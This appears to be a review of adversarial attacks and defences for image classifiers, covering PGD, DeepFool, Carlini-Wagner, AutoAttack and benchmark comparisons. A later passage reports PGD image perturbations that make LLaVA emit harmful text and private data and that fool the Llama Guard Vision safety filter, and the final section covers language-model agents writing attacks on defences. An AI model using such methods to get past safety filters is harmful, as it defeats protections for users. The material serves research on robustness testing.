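Training on a one-step attack is much cheaper. *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) compares ten-step PGD training with N-FGSM, which adds noise to an image and then takes a single gradient step. That reduces the passes per update from 11 to 2. The following accuracies are for CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack:

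| Training | ε = 8/255 | ε = 12/255 | ε = 16/255 | ε = 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-FGSM | 22.68% | 14.57% | 10.30% | 0.00% |
| N-AAER, a modified N-FGSM | 22.93% | 14.73% | 10.35% | 3.46% |
| PGD, ten steps | 23.78% | 15.61% | 10.93% | 4.13% |

At the usual budget of 8/255, the extra PGD steps gain only about one percentage point. At 32/255, plain N-FGSM training fails completely.

The Carlini-Wagner attack is far too slow for most training, which is why Dang, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2025) left it out of their training method in *Studying Various Activation Functions and Non-IID Data for Machine Learning Model Robustness*. In the thorough setting that Carlini and Wagner used to compare losses, the attack needs 200,000 gradients for one image and one target, compared with seven for PGD training on CIFAR-10.

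### What PGD training achieved in 2017

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with a budget of 8/255 and seven steps of 2/255. They used a standard ResNet and a version with layers ten times as wide, and trained each on clean images, FGSM images or PGD images:

| Network and training | Clean images | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, clean | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
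| Standard, FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard, PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide, clean | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide, FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide, PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

FGSM training gave no protection against PGD. Both FGSM-trained networks were more accurate on FGSM images than on clean ones, an effect called label leaking that Kurakin and colleagues had already found on ImageNet. PGD training raised the wide network's accuracy under 20-step PGD from 3.5% to 45.8%, but lowered its accuracy on clean images by 7.9 points.

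Mądry and colleagues stress that robust networks need more capacity, because a boundary that stays far from every image has to be more complicated. On CIFAR-10, widening the PGD-trained network raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1 points. Very small networks trained with PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training could make them accurate.

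Mądry and colleagues also report results labelled "CW", which they obtained by running PGD on the Carlini-Wagner margin loss within the same fixed budget. These are easy to mistake for results of the Carlini-Wagner attack itself, which searches for the smallest perturbation that works. On CIFAR-10, 30 steps of PGD with the margin loss left the wide network with 46.8% accuracy, slightly more than the 45.8% under ordinary 20-step PGD. On MNIST, raising κ to 50 changed the accuracy only from 94.0% to 93.9%, which is unsurprising because pushing an image further past the boundary does not turn a failed attack into a successful one.

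Distance past the boundary matters more when an attacker computes the examples on another network. Seven-step PGD examples computed on an independently trained copy reduced the wide CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 64.2%, but margin-loss examples reduced it only to 78.7%. The margin-loss attack probably stopped altering each image once the copy's label changed, so many images had barely crossed the copy's boundary. Examples computed on a copy trained on clean images had little effect, leaving accuracy at about 86%.

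#### MNIST

The MNIST results look much better. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of clean images correctly and 6.4% under FGSM with a budget of 0.3. After PGD training, the network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly and 89.3% under the strongest test, which used 100 steps and 20 starts.

MNIST images are easier to defend because most of their pixels are almost black or almost white. With a budget of 0.3, a black pixel can rise no higher than about 0.3 and a white one can fall no lower than about 0.7, so any threshold between those values recovers the original pixel. Mądry and colleagues found that the first layer of their trained network had learned to threshold pixels in much this way. It used only three of its 32 filters, each with a single nonzero weight, and so turned the image into three thresholded copies. Accuracy fell sharply once the budget went a little above 0.3. Thresholding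 cannot protect colour photographs in the same way, because their pixels take values across the whole range.

However, thresholding alone was not enough to stop PGD. Mądry and colleagues tried building the features they had found into a network by hand, without adversarial training, but PGD fooled that network on every test image.

### The most robust models now

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of networks trained to resist attack, which it ranks by their accuracy under AutoAttack. In July 2026, Bunzel compared all 186 of its networks with ordinary ones. The leaders in the four categories were:

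| Dataset and budget | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Clean accuracy of the best ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All four leaders use MeanSparse, a 2024 method that modifies a network after training to make it more robust. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) instead ranks a network by Bartoldson and co-workers first on CIFAR-10, perhaps based on an older version of the list. Both networks have the same basic design, WideResNet-94-16.

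Accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 has risen by about 30 points since 2017, with the same limit on perturbation size. The newest network on the leaderboard dates from 2024, so the list may not reflect the latest methods. The 62% accuracy on ImageNet is for a perturbation limit half as large as the one used for CIFAR-10. No CIFAR-100 network reaches 50%.

Robust networks are still less accurate than ordinary ones on clean images. The best ordinary networks differ in design from the robust ones, so Bunzel also compared each robust network with an ordinary one of the same or a related design. On average, the robust networks' clean accuracy was 7.6 points lower on CIFAR-10 under L∞, 17.5 lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet. If we count only pairs with the same design, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points, while the other two hardly change.

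Testing such networks also takes a lot of computation. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses only a quarter of the CIFAR test images because each adversarial example takes dozens of forward and backward passes. Its accuracies are about 0.5% higher than the leaderboard's.

### DeepFool as a measure of robustness

The size of a DeepFool perturbation estimates the distance from an image to the nearest decision boundary, so Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues measure robustness by the average of ‖δ‖₂/‖x‖₂, written ρ. Because ρ needs no perturbation budget, it can compare two networks even if both are easy to fool on every image. Robust accuracy at a budget of 8/255 would be close to 0% for both and would not show which is more robust.

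Two networks can also have the same average distance but different robust accuracy. If the distances for four images are 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09 on one network, and 0.04, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.05 on another, both average 0.0425. At a budget of 0.03, robust accuracy is 50% on the first network and 100% on the second, while at 0.06 it is 25% and 0%. Dividing by ‖x‖ also gives a dark image a higher score than a bright one at the same distance from the boundary.

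#### Fine-tuning on DeepFool images

Two years before PGD training, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tried to make networks more robust by training them on DeepFool images. They took four small networks already trained on MNIST or CIFAR-10 and trained them for five more epochs on perturbed images only, at half the learning rate. Each network's perturbed images stayed the same for all five epochs, whereas PGD training computes new ones as the network changes.

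DeepFool images raised ρ by 50% on the MNIST networks and by about 40% on NIN, the more accurate of the two CIFAR-10 networks. All four networks also made fewer mistakes on clean images afterwards. FGSM images made clean accuracy worse on all four networks and in some cases lowered ρ as well. These are the error rates on clean test images:

| Network | Before fine-tuning | After DeepFool images | After FGSM images |
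|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, MNIST | 1% | 0.8% | 4.4% |
| Fully connected, MNIST | 1.7% | 1.5% | 4.9% |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 11.5% | 11.2% | 21.2% |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 22.6% | 20.0% | 28.6% |

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues blamed the size of the FGSM perturbations for the loss of robustness. To test this, they multiplied DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and 3 before fine-tuning, and the network became less robust. A large enough perturbation can change what an image shows. In one of their examples, a handwritten 1 gradually turns into a 7 as the perturbation grows, so keeping the original label means training the network on a wrong label.

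But size cannot be the whole explanation. The FGSM perturbations for LeNet on MNIST had an average L∞ size of about 0.26, and Mądry and colleagues later trained an MNIST network on perturbations of up to 0.3 without losing much clean accuracy. They recomputed the perturbations for every batch and used several steps, which probably matters at least as much as size.

Training on DeepFool images also improved robustness only modestly in absolute terms. A 40% increase takes NIN's ρ from 0.023 to about 0.032, so a perturbation with about 3% of the image's length is still enough, on average, to change the network's prediction. DeepFool both generated the training images and measured the robustness, and it can overestimate the distance to the boundary.

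FGSM was a less reliable measure of robustness than DeepFool. When researchers fine-tuned NIN on FGSM images at a tenth of the original learning rate, measurements with FGSM overstated the improvement and failed to show a loss of robustness after the first epoch that measurements with DeepFool showed.

#### Choosing which images to label

Active learning is meant to save human effort by having people label only the images that will help the model most. Images near a decision boundary are good candidates, because a new label there can move the boundary. DeepFool is suited to finding these images because it can run on unlabelled images.

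A simpler rule is to pick the image whose top label has the lowest probability, but this can select a different image than DeepFool would. The toy classifier labels both (0.5, 0) and (0.9, 0.5) as A, with probabilities of 56% and 60%. The simpler rule would pick the first point, but DeepFool would pick the second because it is 0.14 from the nearest boundary, compared with 0.2 for the first.

Ducoffe and Precioso (2018) used this idea in *Adversarial Active Learning for Deep Networks*. In their method, people label the images with the smallest DeepFool perturbations. The method then adds each image and its perturbed copy to the training set with the same label, so each human label provides two training examples. This assumes the perturbation is too small to change the correct class, which is normally true of DeepFool.

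### Testing defences and detectors with Carlini-Wagner

Researchers use the Carlini-Wagner attack to test a defence by measuring how much larger a perturbation must be to fool the network once the defence is in place. The best-known defence it has defeated is defensive distillation. The success rate alone is not very informative, because an attack with no limit on perturbation size can fool almost any network.

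Some defences try to detect and reject attacked images rather than classify them correctly. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected* (2017), Carlini and Wagner bypassed all ten of the detectors they examined. They considered both attackers who do not know about the detector and attackers who do. The latter can add the detector to the loss, so that the attack has to both change the label and avoid detection.

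Suppose a detector for the toy classifier rejects any image whose second pixel is above 0.3. The usual Carlini-Wagner attack on B ends at (0.48, 0.36), so the detector catches it. If the loss also penalises a second pixel above 0.3, the attack ends at (0.4, 0.3) instead. The perturbation is then (−0.2, 0.1), with a length of 0.224 instead of 0.2. An attacker who accounts for the detector can therefore evade it with a perturbation only 12% larger, even though it caught every attack that ignored it.

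A similar problem affects defences that add noise. Dang and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD images and noisy images, and also added a little random noise to each test image to disrupt any perturbation. They report an accuracy of 83.0% under DeepFool, compared with 47% for the method they built on. DeepFool does not limit the size of its perturbation, so a successful run always changes the predicted label, however far away the boundary is. The high accuracy therefore probably means that the noise moved many images back across the boundary.

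Random noise can easily undo a DeepFool attack, because DeepFool moves the image only 2% further than needed to reach the boundary. In the toy case, the image ends up 0.004 beyond the boundary, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 per pixel would return it to class A about 42% of the time. A Carlini-Wagner attack with κ = 0.5 ends 0.1 beyond the boundary, and the same noise would undo it less than once in a million tries. Anyone testing a defence that uses noise should therefore raise κ or include the noise in the attack.

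### Attacks on recent vision models

Many current vision models learn mainly from unlabelled images, and researchers use the same attacks to compare them. Çağatan and colleagues attacked seven self-supervised ResNet-50 models and a supervised one on ImageNet. These are the accuracies for five of the eight, with 40 steps for each PGD attack:

| Model | Clean | PGD, L∞ 0.25 | PGD, L∞ 1 | PGD, L2 0.5 | Carlini-Wagner |
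|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 76.13% | 35.39% | 0.28% | 1.90% | 0.02% |
| MoCoV3 | 74.57% | 42.56% | 0.82% | 4.79% | 0.02% |
| Barlow Twins | 71.20% | 42.60% | 1.19% | 5.18% | 0.18% |
| DINO | 75.28% | 25.85% | 0.14% | 0.67% | 0% |
| SwAV | 75.27% | 26.73% | 0.14% | 0.69% | 0% |

The paper does not state the units of the budgets. The numbers make sense if the L∞ budgets are on the 0–255 scale and the L2 budget is on the 0–1 scale. On the 0–1 scale, changing every value of an ImageNet image by 1/255 gives an L2 size of about 1.5, and changing every value by 0.25/255 gives about 0.4. The L2 budget of 0.5 lies between these sizes, and its accuracies lie between those for the two L∞ budgets. If this reading is right, changing each value by at most one brightness step fools every model on nearly every image.

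Çağatan and colleagues conclude that self-supervised models are generally more robust than supervised ones, but their PGD results are more mixed. At the smallest budget, four of the seven self-supervised models did better than the supervised one, but DINO, SimCLR and SwAV did about nine points worse. The PGD settings were also not ideal, because a single FGSM step at the same budget reduced DINO's accuracy further than PGD did, to 24.68%.

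Readers cannot use the Carlini-Wagner column to rank the models, because the attack succeeds almost every time. The average size of the perturbations would have been more informative.

Any advantage of self-supervised training largely disappeared when the models had to label every pixel of an image instead of the whole image. On the Pascal VOC dataset, PGD reduced a standard measure of overlap with the correct regions from 76.9 to 14.1 for Barlow Twins, and from 74.2 to 10.5 for the supervised model.

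#### Models that answer questions about images

PGD also works on models that produce text, if the attacker raises the loss of the text output instead of the loss of a class label. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* applies it to two open models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Llama 3.2 Vision. The test used 500 questions about photographs, and PGD changed only the photograph. Accuracy fell as follows:

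| L∞ budget | LLaVA | Llama 3.2 Vision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87.4% | 42.8% |
| 2/255 | 80.4% | 36.2% |
| 8/255 | 79.0% | 33.0% |
| 16/255 | 76.8% | 36.2% |
| 128/255 | 67.4% | 37.4% |
| 255/255 | 51.4% | 31.4% |

The study finds Llama more robust because its accuracy fell by fewer points at large budgets. However, Llama had fewer correct answers to lose, because its accuracy without an attack was far below the 75.2% that its developer, Meta, reports. That gap is probably due to how the study formatted the questions or images. At 8/255, Llama lost 23% of its original accuracy and LLaVA lost 10%, so LLaVA held up better in relative terms.

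The attack also seems to have been weak. A larger budget includes every perturbation that a smaller one allows, so a perfect attack would never do worse with a larger budget. Yet Llama's accuracy was higher at 128/255 than at 8/255, by slightly more than the study's estimated sampling error of 3 to 4 points. At 255/255, the attacker can replace the photograph with any picture, yet LLaVA still answered half the questions correctly, though it could probably have guessed some of those answers from the question alone.

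The study cites earlier work with similar results. Luke Bailey and co-workers used a targeted attack based on PGD to make a version of LLaVA produce outputs of their choice, including harmful text and private information. They succeeded more than 80% of the time, with budgets between 1/255 and 64/255. PGD can also defeat filters meant to catch harmful content. In tests of one such filter, Meta's Llama Guard Vision, a budget of 8/255 raised the share of harmful content it misclassified from 21% to 70%.

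## Which attack is strongest, and when do they overstate robustness?

The strongest attack depends on the norm. Under L∞, good versions of PGD find smaller perturbations than Carlini-Wagner or DeepFool. Under L2, PGD and Carlini-Wagner do about equally well on average, DeepFool does much worse, and a newer attack called DDN beats all three. Every attack sometimes misses perturbations that exist, which makes the network look more robust than it is.

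### Success rates and distances

Researchers usually report PGD results as a success rate at one perturbation budget, and DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner results as an average perturbation size. A success rate gives one point on the curve of robust accuracy against budget. The median size is the budget at which half the images have changed class, and the mean size is the area under the curve.

PGD's success rate at a fixed budget can't be compared directly with DeepFool's average perturbation size. Suppose PGD succeeds on two of four images at a budget of 0.03, and DeepFool's perturbations for the same images average 0.05. The smallest perturbations with which PGD could succeed might be 0.001, 0.001, 0.031 and 0.031, averaging 0.016, or they might be 0.03, 0.03, 0.2 and 0.2, averaging 0.115. PGD's average would be lower than DeepFool's in the first case and higher in the second, so the success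 rate doesn't show which attack did better. Averaging the sizes of the perturbations PGD actually produces doesn't help, because PGD tends to use its whole budget even when a much smaller change would be enough.

### The 2016 comparison

Carlini and Wagner avoided this problem by comparing their L2 attack with DeepFool, which also looks for the smallest perturbation. Both attacks changed the label of every image, with these mean L2 sizes:

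| Dataset | Carlini-Wagner, easiest target | DeepFool | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.36 | 2.11 | 1.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.17 | 0.85 | 5.0 |
| ImageNet | 0.32 | 0.91 | 2.8 |

Finding the smaller perturbations took much more computation. Carlini and Wagner described their L2 and L∞ attacks as typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones. They gave no exact times because only some of their programs processed many images in parallel. No attack took longer than a few minutes per image.

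Under L∞, Carlini-Wagner's extra computation gained little. On MNIST, iterative FGSM, a close relative of PGD, needed an average perturbation of 0.14, compared with 0.13 for Carlini-Wagner. On CIFAR-10, iterative FGSM needed a smaller perturbation, 0.0078 compared with 0.0092, and on ImageNet the two were equal. Iterative FGSM was also about ten times as fast.

### AttackBench

The most thorough comparison so far is *AttackBench*, in which Cinà and colleagues tested 102 implementations of 20 attacks, taken from six public libraries and from the attacks' inventors. They ran all 102 on five CIFAR-10 networks, one ordinary and four with different defences, and ran 35 of them on four ImageNet networks as well. Every attack was untargeted and used its default settings where possible.

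Each attack could make 2,000 passes through the network per image, counting forward and backward passes separately, which is enough for 1,000 ordinary gradient steps. A limit on steps would have been less fair, because some attacks need several passes per step. The benchmark wraps the network in code that counts the passes. Once an attack reaches the limit, the wrapper returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can't improve further. The wrapper also keeps the smallest successful perturbation, because many programs return only the last one they tried.

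Fixed-budget attacks such as PGD had to be run repeatedly to find the smallest budget that worked for each image. Under L∞, the search started at 1/255 and doubled the budget after a failure or halved it after a success. Once it had one budget that failed and one that worked, it repeatedly tried the midpoint. The steps were split across ten runs, so each run got only about 100.

The limit of 2,000 passes is also tight for Carlini-Wagner. Most versions take 10,000 steps for each value of c by default, so Cinà and colleagues shortened the attack to fit the whole search within the limit.

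#### The optimality score

To rank the attacks, the benchmark combines their results into a "best attack", which uses the smallest perturbation that any of them found for each image. Let ε₀ be the budget at which this best attack has fooled the network on every image. The area under an attack's curve of robust accuracy ρ up to that budget is

A = ∫₀^ε₀ ρ(ε) dε

and the attack's optimality is

ξ = (ρ₀ε₀ − A) / (ρ₀ε₀ − A*)

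Here ρ₀ is the network's clean accuracy and A* is the area for the best attack. An attack scores 1 if it matches the best attack on every image, and 0 if it never succeeds within ε₀. (The printed formula has ρ(ε₀) in place of ρ₀. That would be zero for the best attack, and the accompanying explanation refers to clean accuracy.)

If the smallest known perturbations for four correctly classified images measure 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.09, then ε₀ is 0.09 and A* is the mean of the four sizes, 0.0425. An attack whose perturbations are all twice as large has an area of 0.06, because sizes above ε₀ count as 0.09. Its score is (0.09 − 0.06)/(0.09 − 0.0425), or 63%.

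A single resistant image can greatly change this score. If the fourth image needed 0.9 instead of 0.09, the same attack would score 97%, although its perturbations would still be twice as large as necessary. A score of 90% may therefore not mean the same thing on two different networks.

#### The ranking

The final ranking uses the average score over the networks for each dataset. The following averages are for CIFAR-10 and the best implementation of each attack. APGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and BIM, the basic iterative method, is PGD without a random start.

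| Attack | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|
| APGD | 92.9% | 97.5% |
| APGD, trying several targets | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| DDN | 92.9% | – |
| BIM | 88.3% | 94.6% |
| PGD | 83.0% | 93.2% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 81.8% | 63.0% |
| DeepFool | 40.7% | 46.8% |
| FGSM | 38.2% | 62.9% |

PGD came fourth under L∞, behind three of its variants. On ImageNet, the leaders were again DDN under L2 and targeted APGD under L∞. The benchmark's L0 results cover five attacks, including a version of PGD, which came fourth, but not DeepFool or Carlini-Wagner.

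Carlini-Wagner does better on some networks than it does on average. On the ordinary network, its L2 version scored 96.0%, compared with 98.0% for DDN, 96.1% for PGD and 67.2% for DeepFool. Most of its shortfall against DDN came from a network with a certified defence, where it scored about 60% and DDN scored 88.7%.

DeepFool was barely ahead of FGSM under L2 and well behind it under L∞. Unlike in the 2015 tests, FGSM got a separate budget search for each image, which removed most of its disadvantage. DeepFool's advantage is speed. On the ordinary network, one version of DeepFool stopped after about 80 steps, leaving most of its allowance unused, and took a twelfth as long as DDN.

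#### Different programs for the same attack

The choice of program can matter more than the choice of attack. Depending on the program, average scores under L2 ranged from 54.7% to 83.0% for PGD, from 64.8% to 81.8% for Carlini-Wagner, and from 22.5% to 88.3% for BIM.

Cinà and colleagues traced some of these differences to the code. One library's APGD uses five random starts at each budget where the original uses one, so it runs out of passes before it can try smaller budgets. Under L1, this cut its score from 90.9% to about 26%. Some versions of Carlini-Wagner compute the gradients of two logits in separate backward passes, although one pass could compute the gradient of their difference. On ImageNet under L∞, a version of APGD that uses a rescaled margin loss by default scored 97.0%, while one that uses cross-entropy scored 39.1%.

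Some of the published scores look wrong. One library's APGD made a single forward pass, computed no gradient and did not fool the ordinary network on any new images. The formula gives such an attack a score of 0, but the benchmark lists it at 66.2%. Scores for programs that often fail may therefore be too high. This matters less for the table above, where the best versions succeeded on most or all images.

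The benchmark's creators also invented several of the attacks that did well, including DDN. This didn't necessarily bias the results, since the code is public and APGD, which another group developed, tied with DDN.

### DDN and other successors

DDN stands for "decoupling direction and norm". Jérôme Rony and co-workers published it in 2019 as a faster way to find small L2 perturbations. It needs no constant c, because it controls the perturbation's size directly:

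1. Take a step along the gradient, scaled to a set length.
2. Rescale the whole perturbation to the current radius.
3. If the model now misclassifies the image, shrink the radius by 5%. Otherwise, enlarge it by 5%.

In the toy case, the nearest boundary is 0.2 away. Suppose DDN's perturbation already points straight at it and the radius starts at 0.25. The attack succeeds at 0.25, 0.238, 0.226, 0.214 and 0.204, fails at 0.193, and succeeds again at 0.203. The radius then keeps crossing the boundary, and the smallest successful radius gets closer to 0.2. DeepFool stops at its first success, while DDN shrinks the radius after each success to look for a smaller perturbation.

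The fast minimum-norm attack (FMN) extends the adjustable radius to other norms. It was among the five best attacks under L2 on both datasets. Under L0, σ-zero (2024) ranks first. It replaces the count of changed values with a smooth approximation that has a useful gradient. It scored 98.4% on CIFAR-10, 13 points above second-place FMN, and 99.8% on ImageNet. The benchmark does not include SuperDeepFool.

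Nearly all the leading attacks rescale the gradient, so its original length doesn't determine how far the image moves. Cinà and colleagues also found that none of the attacks that ranked first used a fixed step size. Fewer of the leading attacks used momentum or the Adam optimiser.

### When an attack fails

A failed attack does not prove that a classifier is robust, and a successful one gives only an upper bound on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. A lower bound requires a mathematical proof, which certified defences provide.

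One network in *AttackBench* shows how loose the upper bound can be. Its layers keep only their largest values and set the rest to zero, so its gradient changes abruptly as the image moves. DeepFool changed the label of every image, but its L2 score was only 0.9%, so its perturbations were far larger than necessary. APGD scored 95.8%. DeepFool computes the length of its steps from the gradient, so a misleadingly small gradient probably makes them much too long. PGD doesn't have this weakness because its step length doesn't depend on the size of the gradient.

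#### Gradient masking

Defensive distillation masked its gradients by saturating the softmax, but there are many other ways to mask them. For example, a defence could round each pixel value in the toy case to the nearest 0.1 before classification. A tiny change to a pixel would then usually have no effect, so the gradient would be zero and PGD would never leave its starting point.

An attacker can keep the rounding when computing the scores but ignore it when computing the gradient. Three L∞ steps of 0.06 then move the image from (0.6, 0.2) to (0.42, 0.38). The defence rounds this to (0.4, 0.4), where B scores 1.6 and A scores 1.2, so the attack succeeds.

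In 2018, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner used this technique to examine defences accepted at that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. According to Galloway, Taylor and Moussa's *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018), the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues was the only defence without a mathematical guarantee that lived up to its claims against white-box attacks. Many of the others had masked their gradients or had originally been tested only against weak attacks.

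Several of the defeated defences used randomness, for example by switching off random parts of the network. The gradient then differs from one run to the next, so a step that helps in one run may not help in another. Attackers get around this by averaging the gradient over ten or more runs before each step, so that the attack works against the defence's typical behaviour.

Even the surviving defence protects only against the kind of change it was trained on. Galloway and colleagues attacked the networks of Mądry and colleagues by adding the same value to every pixel, which requires no gradient. They report that the networks could be less robust to such changes than undefended or well-regularised ones. Some of these changes were larger than the limit used in training, so the result does not contradict the original claim.

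#### Warning signs

A white-box attacker can do everything that a weaker attacker can, and a larger budget only adds options. Results that seem to break these rules therefore point to a faulty attack:

- A single long step does more damage than many short ones.
- Accuracy rises with the budget, or stays well above zero when the budget is large enough to erase the picture.
- Adversarial examples from another network do more damage than a direct attack.
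- An attack that uses no gradients succeeds on images where gradient-based attacks fail.

If extra steps make no difference, the attack may have found the best perturbation it can, or it may have no useful gradient to follow. Increasing the perturbation budget helps to tell these apart. Even a robust network has to fail when the budget is large enough, so an attack that still fails at a huge budget is not working.

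### AutoAttack

Tuning an attack for every new defence takes skill, so Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to run without tuning. It combines four attacks, and an image counts as robust only if all four fail.

APGD with cross-entropy comes first. It starts with a step of 2ε and adds momentum. At set points, it halves the step and returns to the best image so far if the loss has risen in fewer than three quarters of the recent steps or if the best loss has stopped improving. This deals with the cycling that a fixed step size causes in ordinary PGD.

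APGD then runs again with a different loss, aiming at nine wrong classes in turn. The untargeted form of this loss is

−(Z_y − max_{i≠y} Z_i) / (Z₍₁₎ − Z₍₃₎)

where Z₍₁₎ and Z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest logits. The top is the gap used in the margin loss, and the division removes the effect of the logits' scale. In the toy case, the fraction is 0.9/1.0. If a defence multiplies all the logits by 100, it becomes 90/100, which is the same. Cross-entropy would give a gradient of zero there, as with defensive distillation. (The targeted form replaces the largest rival with the target and divides by a slightly different gap.)

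FAB, the third attack, extends DeepFool. Both treat the network as linear and project the current image onto the estimated boundary. FAB also projects the original image onto that boundary and moves to a point between the two projections, which keeps the perturbation small. After each success, it steps back towards the original image and continues searching. Because FAB looks for the smallest perturbation, AutoAttack counts a success only if the perturbation it finds fits within the budget.

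The last part, Square, uses no gradients. It changes randomly placed squares of pixels and keeps each change that raises the loss, which it computes from the model's output scores. Gradient masking cannot stop Square directly, though Square needs thousands of tries per image.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but one, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, often by more than 10%. But AutoAttack is a fixed set of attacks, so a defence can be designed to withstand those attacks specifically. An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence.

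### A test case from 2026

*Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization*, a paper from June 2026, reports that training networks with reinforcement learning makes them much harder to attack. During training, the network guesses the class of each image. Half of the guesses are drawn from the network's own predicted probabilities, and the other half are completely random. The network gets a reward of 1 for a correct guess and 0 otherwise.

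The loss equals the cross-entropy loss when the guess is correct and zero when it is wrong. The method therefore amounts to ordinary training that randomly skips images, and it is more likely to skip those that are hard for the network.

The main experiments used a small six-layer network on CIFAR-10, with and without adversarial training. These are the accuracies:

| Test | Ordinary | Reinforcement learning | Ordinary, adversarial | Reinforcement learning, adversarial |
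|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 90.74% | 88.50% | 90.11% | 87.63% |
| PGD, L2 7.0 | 5.00% | 55.77% | 4.96% | 48.63% |
| PGD, L∞ 16/255 | 0.29% | 4.18% | 1.44% | 8.49% |
| PGD examples from the ordinary network | – | 8.29% | 9.53% | 30.88% |
| AutoAttack | 11.6% | 11.96% | 19.55% | 32.41% |

The L2 attack overstated the benefit of reinforcement learning because it missed adversarial examples for at least half of all test images. Under this attack, accuracy was 56% with reinforcement learning and 5% without it. The L∞ attack reduced the accuracy of the network with reinforcement learning to 4.18%. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image by 16/255 gives an L2 size of 3.48, so every perturbation in the L∞ test also fits within the L2 budget of 7.0. The network's true accuracy at that L2 budget can therefore be no higher than 4.18%.

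According to the paper, one attack may work better than the other because L∞ PGD uses only the signs of the gradient, which discards much of the information that reinforcement learning disrupts. The network is still not robust under L2, since the perturbations exist either way.

Transferred examples also show that a direct attack can overstate robustness. Examples computed on the ordinary network cut the accuracy of the network trained with reinforcement learning to 8.29%, while the direct attack left it at around half. *Reinforcement Learning Disrupts Gradient-Based Adversarial Optimization* acknowledges this and concludes that the training hides adversarial examples from gradient-based attacks without removing them.

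The L2 attack was weak even on ordinary networks. An ordinary ResNet-18 kept 46.08% accuracy at a budget of 7.0, which the paper attributes to the network's design. But in tests by Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, SuperDeepFool fooled ResNet-18 with a median L2 perturbation of only about 0.2.

#### Why PGD failed

A likely cause is the step size, which stayed at 0.3 for all 250 steps. Successive gradients pointed in similar directions on the ordinary network, with a cosine of about 0.8, but on the reinforcement-learning network the cosine was about −0.2, so the gradient tended to turn back on itself after each step. This happens when steps are too long and overshoot the best point. APGD shortens its steps in such cases, and with cross-entropy it reduced the two networks to similar accuracies, 15.42% and 16.71%.

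Another explanation in the paper is that the gradients are small, about 0.1 compared with 0.6 on the ordinary network. This is less convincing because L2 PGD divides the gradient by its length before every step.

#### Which other attacks the study included

The paper tested only one gradient-free attack, Square, as part of AutoAttack. It reports a separate column for each attack in AutoAttack and concludes from the last one that reinforcement learning gives no advantage against Square. But the columns look cumulative, because accuracy never rises from one to the next and the columns for targeted APGD and FAB are identical for all twelve networks tested. If so, 11.96% is the accuracy after all four attacks, Square lowered it from 13.73%, and the paper has no result for Square alone.

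It also ran no attack designed for networks trained by reinforcement learning, which it lists as a gap. The transferred examples come closest, since an attacker who knew about the training could choose them for that reason. Obvious next tests would be L2 PGD with shrinking steps, the margin loss and many random starts.

Combining reinforcement learning with adversarial training gave 12.9 points higher accuracy under AutoAttack than ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10. The gain was only about one point on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. The reinforcement-learning networks trained for 2,000 epochs and the others for 100, so some of the gain may come from seeing many more adversarial examples.

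### Can AI agents write the attacks?

Testing a defence properly often requires an expert to write a new attack for it. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could write such attacks. From more than 600,000 papers, they collected 51 working implementations of published defences, then added 24 simplified ones from a course for people learning to attack defences. The model is given a defence's code and 1,000 images, which it must perturb within a standard L∞ budget. The defence counts as broken if the perturbations cut its accuracy to less than half its accuracy on the unperturbed images.

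General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues therefore built an agent that divides the work into four steps. With the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it got this far on the 51 published defences:

| Step | Defences completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defended network on an image | 31 |
| Make the whole defence differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working FGSM attack | 13 |
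| Extend it to a successful PGD attack | 11 |

Many of the failures came from gradient masking. In one case, an operation had no gradient, so the model substituted the sum of the input pixels, which was useless for finding adversarial examples. When a masked gradient stopped PGD from working, the model never found the right fix. The models also failed to break any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, mostly because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have.

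Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 simplified defences but only 6 of the 51 published ones. Carlini and colleagues attribute the gap to the published code, where the flaw is often buried among a thousand unrelated lines.

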